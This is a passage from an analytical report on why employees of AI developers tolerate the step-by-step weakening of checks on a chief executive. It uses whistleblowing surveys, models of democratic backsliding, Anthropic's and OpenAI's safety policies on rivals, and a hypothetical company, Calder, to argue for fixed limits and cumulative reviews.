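*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 had reported it to somebody who could act on it, and 1,312 had not reported it at all. The survey measured loyalty by how much worries about harming the organisation or getting a colleague into trouble would influence a decision to report. Each extra point of loyalty, on a four-point scale, was associated with about 12% lower odds of reporting, while each extra point of concern for people outside the organisation, on a five-point scale,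 was associated with 32% higher odds. Across the full range of each scale, loyalty would cut the odds by about a third, and concern for others would triple them.

Fear of reprisal predicted what these employees said they would do in a hypothetical case, but not whether they had reported anything. This fear may therefore explain less of the silence than people assume, although federal employees generally have more job protection than staff at a technology company.

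The association with loyalty became marginal once Dungan and colleagues controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. Employees also answered after the event, so some who had kept quiet may have come to see their silence as loyalty. A more controlled study of American workers found the same general pattern, but earlier reviews found inconsistent links between moral values and whistleblowing. There is better evidence that concern for outsiders makes people speak up than that loyalty keeps them quiet.

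### When loyal insiders object

Devotion to a mission also leads some people to object. For example, the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 appealed to the company's mission. Waytz and colleagues cite earlier researchers who consider whistleblowers more loyal than colleagues who watch and do nothing, because whistleblowers may believe that exposing wrongdoing helps the organisation. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society as a whole.

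An AI developer may say that it exists to benefit humanity. Among federal employees, concern for outsiders was associated with reporting, and loyalty to the organisation with silence. Commitment to the developer's mission can resemble either attitude, depending on whether the insider thinks that whatever is good for the company is good for humanity.

Suppose an insider values a check only for what it does for the mission, and let s be the strength of her devotion. The value of the check and the harm from stopping the step both grow with s, so she objects when

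q·s(dM − L) > c

In the earlier example, the insider let each of ten small steps pass because the expected gain from objecting, 0.16, did not justify a personal loss of 1. If she cared seven times as much about the mission, the gain would be 1.12, and she would object. But greater devotion has this effect only if she thinks the check does more for the mission than the step would. If she thinks the opposite, she won't object however devoted she is, and greater devotion might lead her to help push the step through. Leaders who want devoted staff to accept a step therefore only have to persuade them that the check is obstructing the mission.

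This is harder when the mission and the reasons for each check are written down, independently of the leader. Suppose Calder's charter says that safety reports go to the whole board because directors cannot supervise what they cannot see. An employee who opposes step 2 can quote that sentence to show that she is defending the mission rather than attacking its leader. If the mission is only what the founder most recently said it was, he can tell her that she has misunderstood it.

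A vague text won't help much, since both sides of almost any dispute at Calder could claim to be making AI benefit everyone. Someone other than the chief executive must control the text, or he can rewrite the mission and its checks together. Staff also need to know where to take an objection. In the survey that Dungan and colleagues analysed, employees who understood the role of watchdog agencies were more likely to have reported wrongdoing.

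The insider's decision also depends on whether anyone else could lead the project. Suppose she values success at 20 units and gives the project a 50% chance under its founder but 30% under a successor. She thinks blocking the large proposal has a 50% chance of making the founder leave. L is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2, as in the original example, and she objects. If she thinks the project cannot succeed without him, L rises to 5, her expected gain falls to 1, and she stays silent. With a deputy who would have a 45% chance of success, L would be 0.5 and her expected gain 1.9. Companies usually prepare successors in case the chief executive falls ill or leaves, but having a trusted deputy also makes it easier to refuse the chief executive's requests.

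## Fear of rivals

An insider who cares about the mission may worry less about her own project failing than about who would succeed in its place. Leaders can therefore admit that a check is valuable and still ask her to give it up because of a competitor. Their argument goes like this:

1. If we slow down, a worse actor will win.
2. This check slows us down.
3. So this check must yield.

Calder's chief executive relies on the fear of rivals in step 3, when he asks for the power to waive a danger threshold if a rival is about to release a similar model.

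### Weighing the rival against the check

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also depends on how much the delay changes the odds of winning and how much good the check does if the project wins.

Let p be the project's chance of winning if it keeps the check, and Δ the extra chance it gains by dropping it. Winning is worth V with the check in place and W without it, and a rival's victory is worth R. Keeping the check gives the better expected outcome if

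pV + (1 − p)R > (p + Δ)W + (1 − p − Δ)R

which simplifies to

p(V − W) > Δ(W − R)

The left side is the value of the check (dM in the earlier inequality), and the right side is the harm to the project from keeping it (L). Suppose V = 100, W = 80, R = 40 and p = 0.5, and that dropping the check adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning. The check is then worth 10 and the harm is 2, the same values as in the original example, where the insider opposed a single large proposal.

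This table shows how her expected gain changes if the rival looks worse or the check slows the project less. The numbers are again hypothetical, and she objects only if the gain is more than the 1 she would personally lose by objecting.

| Value of a rival's victory | Check costs no speed | Check costs 2 points | Check costs 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| −20 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
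| −120 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, an insider is more forgiving when the rival is worse, just as voters are when the candidates are further apart. But a voter who deserts her candidate helps give the opponent the whole office, while an insider who defends a check gives the rival a few points at most. If the check doesn't slow the project, she should object to its erosion no matter how frightening the rival is.

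When an insider is asked about a rule change that would remove a check, the relevant comparison is between her project with the check and the same project without it. She might instead compare her chief executive with the rival's and conclude that hers deserves the benefit of the doubt, but that reasoning would excuse almost anything he proposed.

### Would a worse actor win?

The first premise holds only if a rival is close behind and determined to keep going. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

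How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. If Calder is four months ahead, a veto that causes a six-week delay leaves it ahead. Three such vetoes would take eighteen weeks and use up the lead, so an insider should consider the delays together, as she should the steps.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently didn't think six weeks would ruin it. Their opinion is weak evidence about the race, though, because they care about future profits and not about who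 builds the most powerful system first.

The argument also requires the rival to be worse than Calder, and each time insiders use it to accept weaker checks, the difference shrinks. Suppose that Calder's victory would be worth 100 with all its checks, that the rival's would be worth 40, and that each of the five steps takes 15 away from Calder's. After four steps the two victories are worth the same. After the fifth, Calder's is worth 25, and Calder has become the worse actor. An insider who still thinks of the company as it was two years ago will not notice the change.

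### Does the check cost any speed?

At Calder, the committee's veto and the danger threshold, which the leaders weaken in steps 1 and 3, do slow the project down by making it wait. The checks they weaken in the other steps mostly limit the chief executive's power and cause little delay. A safety report reaches seven directors as quickly as it reaches one person. An employee's written objection can go to the committee while work continues. The board's power to dismiss the chief executive by majority vote causes no delay until the board uses it.

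Leaders can still describe these checks as slow. Calder's chief executive defends step 5 by pointing out that decisions now take hours and the board meets monthly. That is a good reason to let a few directors approve urgent decisions within a day, but it doesn't explain why dismissing him should take a unanimous vote.

Some checks make secrets harder to keep. If more people read the safety reports, for example, a rival is more likely to obtain one. A company can reduce this risk and still keep directors and researchers informed by having them read the reports in a secure room.

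In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give examples of checks that Anthropic could have adopted whatever its competitors did. It could have required the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level, or promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They thought such commitments would demand relatively little of the company and make it meaningfully more accountable.

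When checks do slow a project down, its leaders could respond to a rival without dropping them. They could pay for a faster test, or let the board grant a waiver for a single release.

### Believing that the other side will cheat first

Voters also excuse their own side's breaches by pointing to an opponent. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) examined whether people accept breaches of democratic rules because they expect the other party to break the rules first.

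In a study of 1,973 Americans, Braley and colleagues found that partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other party's supporters would do so. This was a correlation, so it might instead reflect that people who are ready to break rules assume everybody else is too.

In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, Braley and colleagues showed partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought. The participants then became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. So at least part of their tolerance for norm-breaking came from a mistaken belief about their opponents.

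The correction also worked in Germany, where voters face several opposing parties instead of one. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke found in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* that it lowered willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standardised effect was 8% larger than in the original study.

That is a drop of about a quarter, so most of the willingness remained. The method also depends on opponents being less likely to break the rules than people fear. If a rival does intend to break them, accurate information will make people more tolerant of breaches by their own side.

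### Do laboratory staff misjudge their rivals?

Staff at an AI developer could make the same mistake. They would overestimate L if they overestimated how close a rival is, or how willing it is to release dangerous models without safeguards.

Insiders can misjudge a rival project more easily than voters can misjudge an opposing party, whose programme they can read. Karnofsky wrote that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have and, to a significant extent, even how capable their models are, especially models that they are still training or using only internally.

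Some public evidence suggests that rivals are more cautious than a pessimist would expect. Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within a few months of its own first policy in 2023. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that senior staff of competing developers signed a joint petition in July 2026 for tools to slow AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the industry might have to pace itself so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

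But a company can publish a framework or support a slowdown in principle and still race. Its staff may also want something different from what management decides. Karnofsky could be right about the companies just behind the leaders even if most people at the leading companies would prefer to slow down.

To find out whether staff misjudge their rivals, researchers could ask people at each laboratory whether they would support waiving a safety rule to keep up with a competitor, and then ask them to guess how staff elsewhere had answered. If the guesses were too pessimistic, publishing the real answers might have the same effect as the correction Braley and colleagues gave voters.

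### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's safety policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The policy had an exception for the conduct of rivals, and Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew.

| Version | When Anthropic could accept weaker safeguards than it had planned |
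| --- | --- |
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | In general. Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever others do, but commits to the stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead |

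Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes its latest change to a collective action problem among rival developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

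In its announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons other than rivals, including a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. It said its current safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons had come at a reasonable cost, but some protections planned for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, a RAND report had described the highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

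Karnofsky also gave a reason unrelated to rivals. Declaring a model dangerous could have forced a very damaging pause, so people at Anthropic were under enormous pressure to find that it was not dangerous. Karnofsky didn't think their judgements had been unreasonable, but wanted to remove the pressure. This is a serious objection to strict thresholds, because a check that distorts the evidence it depends on may not protect anyone.

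The revision treated speed and power differently. It dropped the commitment to pause, which could have caused months of delay, but kept anonymous reporting of violations and a promise to protect those who report them. It also made the argument about rivals harder to use in one respect. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparison with other developers.

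By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also required the trust's approval for the choice of external reviewers. But it slightly weakened one check on the leaders. In February, Anthropic had promised unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July, it promised them to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

The later version also says that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in situations its commitments do not cover. The six-week delay in November suggests this was sincere. But the chief executive chose that delay and could have released the model instead, so the delay was not a check on the chief executive.

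### How staff received the revision

Karnofsky described a common reaction as reluctant agreement mixed with sadness, which in this report's terms is tolerance through calculation. Karnofsky approved of the new policy and was excited about it rather than sad. People inside the company also debated whether its new public goals for safety would motivate teams as strongly as the threat of a pause had.

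A critic replying to Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company to the mast. The critic argued that staff had used the pause commitment to answer outsiders' doubts, and that removing it broke a promise. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that an earlier statement quoted against the company had only described the policy at the time. Hubinger added that the old approach depended on governments turning such policies into law, which had become extremely unlikely.

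Karnofsky designed the revision and the critic had argued with the company for years, so neither is a neutral source on what most staff thought. Still, their accounts suggest that some employees thought the commitment was more binding than its text made it, since the text had always allowed Anthropic to change it.

Outsiders were divided as well. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the loss of hard commitments but preferred an open break with them to a silent one later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own rules, in which case Anthropic's fear of less careful rivals would have helped make its rivals less careful.

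### OpenAI's provision on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

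These conditions answer several objections to the rival argument. Other people can verify that a release happened, whereas Anthropic's revision rests partly on a forecast. The duty to tell the public also prevents leaders from invoking a rival that only they can see.

The limits are looser than they look. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one may seem to add little risk, which makes the condition about overall risk easier to satisfy. OpenAI included the condition that it stay more careful than its least careful competitor to avoid a race to the bottom, but it can meet that condition and still keep lowering its standard as the competitor does.

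OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. Fortune (2025) reported that people outside the company criticized the provision when the framework came out.

### When no rival is left

No competitor could overtake a project with a decisive strategic advantage. Dropping a check then adds nothing to the project's chance of winning, so Δ is zero and the argument from rivals fails. The check also matters more. In the earlier example, it was worth 10 when the project had a 50% chance of winning, and it would be worth 20 if victory were certain.

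The insider no longer has any reason to excuse the leaders. If her objection still had a 20% chance of success, she would now expect to gain 4 from objecting, well above her personal cost of 1. But if AI has taken over her work and the board no longer sees the safety reports, that chance may have fallen to 5% or less. Her expected gain is then no more than 1, so she stays silent.

Restoring a check would also require the leaders to act, whereas insiders could have kept it just by blocking its removal. After step 5, Calder's chief executive has the final say on releases and can keep it by doing nothing, so a temporary emergency can produce a permanent change.

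Habit makes the company less likely to restore its checks. After years of racing, it will have hired people who like to work fast and promoted those who found ways around delays. Many of its staff will never have worked under the old veto and may see the chief executive's extra powers as the normal way to run a laboratory.

Insiders may not know that the race is over. The project's leaders know the most about its unreleased models, and they benefit if staff believe that a rival is close. The leaders may also be wrong about how close a rival is, since rivals hide their best work too.

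In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because the promise requires clear evidence of a lead, it does not bind the company when rivals' progress is uncertain. A stricter rule would require Anthropic to assume it has the lead unless its leaders can show an independent body that a rival is close.

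Calder could apply the same principle to every check it loosens because of a competitor. After six months, the check would be restored unless the board reviewed the evidence and voted to renew the change.

Leaders can also find new rivals. A company that has pulled ahead of its domestic competitors can point to a foreign state, and after that to thieves who might steal the model or to its own government. The fear of falling behind can easily become a fear of losing a lead. Anthropic, for example, wrote that democracies have a substantial lead in the computing power used for AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. Such a lead is far from a decisive advantage, and protecting it may be sensible.

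Another argument for speed would apply even if a developer had no rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Each month of delay may lead to more deaths of this kind. Amodei nevertheless concludes that developers must slow down. Like the argument about rivals, this one applies only to checks that take time, so it is not a reason to keep safety reports from the board.

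### What a verified slowdown would change

Axios described the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but it does better by racing whatever the others do. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that survival depends on coordinating to slow down.

An agreement would reduce Δ, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves the order of the race unchanged. If the rival is the worst in the table, whose victory is worth −120, the insider gains nothing by objecting when Δ is 5 points. If an agreement reduced Δ to 1 point, L would fall from 10 to 2 and her expected gain would rise to 1.6, so she would object even though her opinion of the rival had not changed.

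Without verification, she would have little reason to believe in the agreement. Each side could suspect the other of training a model in secret, and leaders could use that suspicion to justify their own exceptions. Inspectors who tracked AI chips and checked how developers used them would give staff evidence. Like the corrections in the voter experiments, their findings might show that the other side was more restrained than people had feared. If the inspectors found cheating, staff would know that the leaders had a real problem.

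Inspection could also trigger commitments that companies have already made. Anthropic's policy commits it to match or exceed its competitors' precautions, and delay if necessary, if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. This condition requires strong evidence about every such competitor, which is hard to get while they keep their safeguards secret.

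One developer outside the agreement could also keep the promise from taking effect. Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the present situation, because some companies would rather catch up than have everyone slow down. If he is right, a voluntary agreement won't hold, and governments would have to impose the limits. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's November 2026 proposals for legislation include a speed limit on AI that improves itself and outside evaluators with employee-like access.

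Evaluators with that kind of access could also see how far ahead a project was, and whether a check that its leaders called too slow had delayed anything. But a law that limited only the pace of development would leave the leaders free to weaken checks on their own power. Calder, for example, could comply with such a law and still send its safety reports to one person.

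## Why each step is hard to judge

An insider with no shares in Calder, no special loyalty to its leaders and no fear of rivals could still misjudge what was happening to its checks. She might read every announcement, weigh every reason honestly and conclude each time that little was wrong. One cause is that a leader who wants to escape control will often propose the same change as one who wants a better-run company.

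### Leaders with hidden motives

In 2018 a Polish law made Supreme Court judges retire at 65, which would have removed 27 of them, including the chief justice, whose term had not ended. The governing party, Law and Justice, said the courts were still full of people from the communist regime, according to The Monkey Cage's *Poland may be forcibly retiring dozens of supreme court justices* (2018). Nalepa explains that many voters could believe this because the Constitutional Tribunal had struck down laws to vet officials for ties to the communist secret police, so judges had largely escaped vetting. The new law could therefore appeal both to people who sincerely wanted to deal with the communist past and to people who wanted obedient courts.

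*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models this kind of uncertainty. The leader is either an ideologue, who wants a sweeping policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants the same policy but also power for its own sake. Citizens don't know which he is, but they believe he is a closet autocrat with probability α. He proposes a reform of size r, between 0 and 1, that expands his powers. Citizens see it and then decide whether to keep him.

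Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, give a compact version. A citizen whose favourite policy is b loses (x − b)² if the leader adopts policy x, and loses a further r² if he is a closet autocrat. Both kinds of leader go as far as the reform allows, so x equals r. If she replaces the leader, policy returns to 0 and she loses b². She therefore keeps him if

(r − b)² + αr² ≤ b²

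which simplifies to

r ≤ 2b / (1 + α)

She tolerates a larger reform if she wants more change or trusts the leader more. If she prefers a reform of b = 0.4 and sees a probability of α = 0.1 that the leader is a closet autocrat, she accepts any reform up to 0.73. She would accept only up to 0.4 from a leader she knew to be a closet autocrat. If the reform is 0.7, her expected loss is 0.14 with the leader and 0.16 without him, so she keeps him. If he turns out to be a closet autocrat, she loses 0.58.

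A closet autocrat can exploit this by proposing exactly what an ideologue would propose, so the citizen learns nothing about him from the reform. She made a reasonable bet that turned out badly, unlike the voters in Graham and Svolik's model, who knowingly trade democracy for policy.

Suspicion also has drawbacks. When closet autocrats are common, citizens may keep only leaders whose reforms are too modest to deliver the policies the citizens want. Likewise, if Calder's board refused every change, it could be left with a safety test that no longer detects anything.

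Step 3 at Calder, the power to waive the danger threshold, fits the model well. A chief executive who fears a careless rival needs that power, but one who simply dislikes thresholds would want it too, and nobody can tell which kind they have until the chief executive uses it.

### Adding up ambiguous steps

A single ambiguous step is weak evidence about a leader, but several can be strong evidence if people consider them together. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Calder's chief executive is trying to escape the company's checks. Suppose also that a leader who is trying to escape them takes each ambiguous step with probability 0.9, and a well-meaning leader takes it with probability 0.6. Each step the chief executive takes then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

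A blatant step, such as locking the directors out, might have a probability of 0.5 under the first kind of leader and 0.01 under the second. Seeing that step would multiply the odds that the leader is the first kind by 50. All these numbers are hypothetical.

| What the insider has seen | Estimate if she keeps count | Estimate if she judges each step afresh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ambiguous step | 14% | 14% |
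| Two | 20% | 14% |
| Three | 27% | 14% |
| Four | 36% | 14% |
| Five | 46% | 14% |
| One blatant step and nothing else | 85% | 85% |

The right-hand column describes someone who goes back to 10% before each announcement. She judges each step correctly on its own but forgets what she has already learned, an easy mistake to make when the steps come months apart and concern different departments.

The difference can decide whether she objects. Suppose a successful objection would save checks that are worth 20 to her if the chief executive wants to escape them and 2 if he doesn't, but would set the project back by 2. If she has a 20% chance of succeeding, her expected gain is 3.6 times her estimate of the probability that he wants to escape the checks. At an estimate of 14%, the gain is 0.51, well below the 1 she would personally lose by objecting in the earlier examples. If she keeps count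 of the steps, her expected gain reaches 0.98 at the third step and 1.3 at the fourth, where she objects. By then, step 2 may already have lowered her chance of success.

The 46% figure assumes that, for a given kind of leader, taking one step doesn't make another more or less likely. That may be wrong at Calder, where a single leak could explain both the restricted reports in step 2 and the new route for objections in step 4. If those two count as one piece of evidence, the estimate after all five steps is 36%.

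She should also count the occasions when the chief executive could have weakened a check but left it alone, because otherwise she will become too suspicious. On the same assumptions, a well-meaning leader does this 40% of the time and the other kind 10%, so each occasion divides the odds that he is the other kind by four. One such occasion would lower her estimate after five steps from 46% to 17%.

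People who count the steps correctly can still disagree because they started with different opinions of the leader. Five steps raise an admirer's suspicion from 1% to 7% and a critic's from 50% to 88%. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?* (2026), a survey experiment in Poland, found that supporters of both the government and the opposition thought a reform of checks and balances was well meant if their own party proposed it and malicious if another party did.

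Insiders can make a step less ambiguous by proposing another way to achieve its stated purpose. If the stated purpose of step 2 is to prevent leaks, for example, they could propose that directors read the safety reports in a secure room. Suppose that a well-meaning leader would refuse this offer 20% of the time and a leader trying to escape checks would refuse it 70% of the time. If an insider had put the chance that the leader is trying to escape checks at 14%, a refusal would raise it to 37%, about as much as three additional ambiguous steps would.

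A similar test applies to the Polish retirement law. A government worried about communist-era judges could have examined their records instead of their ages. The law also covered older judges who had joined the bench after 1989, and it let the justice minister decide which of them could stay on.

### Gaining support by retreating

So far the insider has judged every step by the same standard. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato model what can happen if that standard moves. A leader first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm. If he does, he then decides whether to carry the challenge through or partly retreat. Between these decisions, citizens form an expectation of the outcome. This expectation becomes their reference point, the standard by which they judge his next act.

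A citizen's material payoff is

u = θ(1 + d) − d

where d measures how far the leader finally goes. It is 0 if he never challenges the norm and 1 if he carries the challenge through. θ measures how much she likes the direction of his policies, and anyone with θ below 1 would rather he left the norm alone. Her overall judgement of him is

v = u + η(u − e)

where e is the payoff she expected after the challenge, and η is the weight she gives to relief or disappointment. She supports him if v is at least zero.

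For example, a moderate supporter might have θ = 0.5 and η = 1. A partial retreat leaves d at 0.3, but after the challenge she expects 0.8 on average, because most leaders who start eroding checks go on to remove them entirely. Her reference point is then 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.8 = 0.1.

| What the leader does | Material payoff | Relief or disappointment | Overall judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respects the norm | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
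| Challenges it, then partly retreats | 0.35 | +0.25 | 0.60 |
| Challenges it and carries the challenge through | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

When a leader challenges a norm and then partly retreats, a citizen can think better of him than if he had respected the norm, even though she is materially worse off. This can win over an opponent. A citizen with θ = −0.1 would judge a norm-respecting leader at −0.10 and withhold her support, but after the challenge and partial retreat she judges him at 0.12 and supports him. She feels relief at the retreat only because she disliked the challenge.

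This strategy works only if citizens are unsure what the leader wants. If the moderate supporter had known that he would retreat, her judgement would have been 0.35, lower than if he had respected the norm. The strategy also depends on other leaders who keep going instead of retreating, because citizens' expectations in the model are correct on average.

If stronger checks limit the damage that remains after a leader partly retreats, the retreat leaves citizens less harmed and more relieved. Leaders may then challenge norms more often, though less severely.

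Grillo and Prato point to Boris Johnson's suspension of the British Parliament in 2019, which 46% of the public opposed and 30% supported. Johnson's net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, Johnson promised not to seek another, and by the end of October his net approval had risen to +2%. The polls fit Grillo and Prato's model but don't prove it, because the new withdrawal agreement Johnson reached with the European Union that October may also have raised his approval. In Poland, support for Law and Justice fell from about 40% to 35% over a proposed abortion ban in 2016, then recovered to 38% after the party dropped the proposal.

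In Grillo and Prato's model, retreating from a challenge to a norm restores or increases a leader's support. Growing used to breaches is a different process, because a leader would have no reason to retreat if each challenge simply made people care less about the next. Leaders might also challenge a norm to find out how much the public will accept and back down when it resists, but Grillo and Prato argue that this kind of retreat should come with a sharp fall in popularity.

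At Calder, the chief executive could begin step 1 by announcing that he will abolish the safety committee. Staff protest, and a week later he agrees to keep it as an adviser. Many are relieved, and some trust him more because he listened. The committee has still lost its veto, as it would have if he had proposed step 1 from the start. He may really have asked for too much and changed his mind, so insiders can't infer his motives from the retreat. But they can judge the result by comparing the compromise with the rule that applied before the announcement.

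What insiders have already accepted can also move the starting point. Grillo and colleagues describe a model in which a court or legislature lets a leader expand his powers because it might want him to have them in an emergency. If it refuses the first expansion, the original limits stay, but if it accepts the first and refuses the second, the leader keeps the powers he gained from the first. Similarly, a Calder director who votes against step 3 doesn't get the safety committee's veto back.

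### Steps that do no harm yet

Some steps are hard to judge because they do no harm until somebody uses them. Clayton calls these groundwork actions. For example, Hungary enlarged a high court and adopted new rules for nominating judges before the government filled the new seats with loyalists.

In August 2022, Clayton gave each of 2,914 Americans one of three descriptions of a state legislature. The first described the majority party passing a law that let the legislature review the vote count and reject election results. The second described the same law, but added that the party later lost an election, claimed fraud on very little evidence and used the law to reject the result. The third described a harmless action.

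| What respondents read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless action | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| The new law | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The new law and its use | 75.1% | About a third |

Nearly two thirds of respondents saw a threat in the law before anyone had used it, so people do notice groundwork. But support for the law was still more than ten points higher than when people knew how the party would use it. Respondents also had trouble telling danger from ordinary politics, and more than two in five saw a threat in the harmless action. If a Calder employee is alarmed by step 2, her colleagues may remember that she was just as alarmed by a new expenses policy.

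*Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) found that presenting such a step as good for democracy had much less effect than in Clayton's experiments. Its 3,008 American respondents read a realistic news story in which opponents and an independent organisation criticised a similar election law. The governing party's justification made little difference, and many people could not recall it. In Poland, where the researchers made sure respondents paid attention to the justification, it raised support slightly, and only among the party's own voters. The effect may have been smaller than in Clayton's experiments because these readers also saw the other side's case. Calder has no opposition party, so when the chief executive announces a change, his explanation may be the only one staff read.

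None of Calder's five steps does any harm on the day it takes effect.

| Step | Harmless until |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The safety committee only advises | The chief executive ignores good advice |
| 2. Its reports go only to him | The directors need to judge a release or a waiver |
| 3. He can waive the danger threshold | A rival seems close to releasing a similar model |
| 4. Objections go through managers and lawyers | An employee learns that a waiver was unjustified |
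| 5. He has the final say, and dismissing him takes a unanimous vote | Most directors want him gone |

The steps also make one another more dangerous. Step 2, for example, leaves few people able to judge a waiver. An insider who assesses the five changes separately misses the ten pairs in which they can combine.

Groundwork may go unnoticed for years if its main effect is to prevent something. Suppose four of Calder's seven directors privately want to dismiss the chief executive after step 5. They know they can't win, so they never call a vote, and the staff see a board that seems content.

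### Rising or falling severity

*Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung, 2025) points out that the two models suggest opposite ways to order a series of breaches, and introduces an experiment to compare them. A closet autocrat who wants to pass for an ideologue should begin with mild steps and leave severe ones until people can no longer remove him. A leader who wants to benefit from people's relief should begin with a severe step and follow it with milder ones.

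Calder's five steps mostly rise in severity, from a committee's veto to the board's power over the chief executive. In a series that falls in severity, the chief executive might first demand complete control of the company, then settle for the final say on releases. After that, a change to who receives safety reports would seem trivial.

He could also combine the two orders by opening each step in a rising series with an exaggerated demand, but that would be risky. An insider who keeps count will treat the demand as evidence even after he withdraws it, and she would learn much more about him from a demand to abolish the board than from a change to a distribution list.

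Insiders who watch only for escalation would miss a series in which each step is less severe than the last. Which kind of check is being weakened may be a better warning sign. *How Autocratization Unfolds* examined 63 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2022 and found that institutions that oversee the government, such as courts and legislatures, generally weakened first, while accountability to voters weakened last. If companies follow the same pattern, committees and reporting lines will deteriorate while the board can still dismiss the chief executive, which would be the time to act.

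### Limits set in advance

A company can make ambiguous steps easier to judge by agreeing beforehand which changes would go too far. Calder's founding rules might, for example, bar anyone from both deciding on a release and controlling who sees the safety evidence. Step 2 would then break a known rule, whatever the reason for taking it.

Such a limit also makes the step more informative about the leader's motives, because a well-meaning leader who knows the limit will usually find another solution. Suppose the limit reduces the chance of step 2 from 0.6 to 0.1 under a well-meaning leader, and from 0.9 to 0.6 under one who wants to escape checks. If the step happens anyway, the insider's estimate of the chance that the leader wants to escape checks rises from 10% to 40%. Without the limit, it would rise only to 14%.

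The limit has to be one that good leaders can follow. If Calder banned every change to the safety committee, a well-meaning chief executive would eventually have to break the ban, and people would learn little about his intentions when he did. A rule about who holds which powers leaves more room to improve procedures than a rule that preserves every one of them.

### Reviewing all the changes together

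Limits set in advance will miss changes that nobody foresaw, so Calder could periodically review the cumulative effect of its rule changes. Reviewers not chosen by the chief executive would compare the current rules with the founding ones. They would ask what he can now do alone that he once could not, and whether they would approve all the changes if he proposed them together today. They would also ask whether the reasons for each change turned out to be true, and credit him for any check he had strengthened.

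This review would address each source of error. The reviewers would consider the evidence from all five steps together, judge the steps against the founding rules as a fixed baseline, and look for groundwork that becomes dangerous when steps are combined. If they would have rejected the package, the founding rules should return automatically. Without that automatic return, a refusal would leave the chief executive's existing gains in place.

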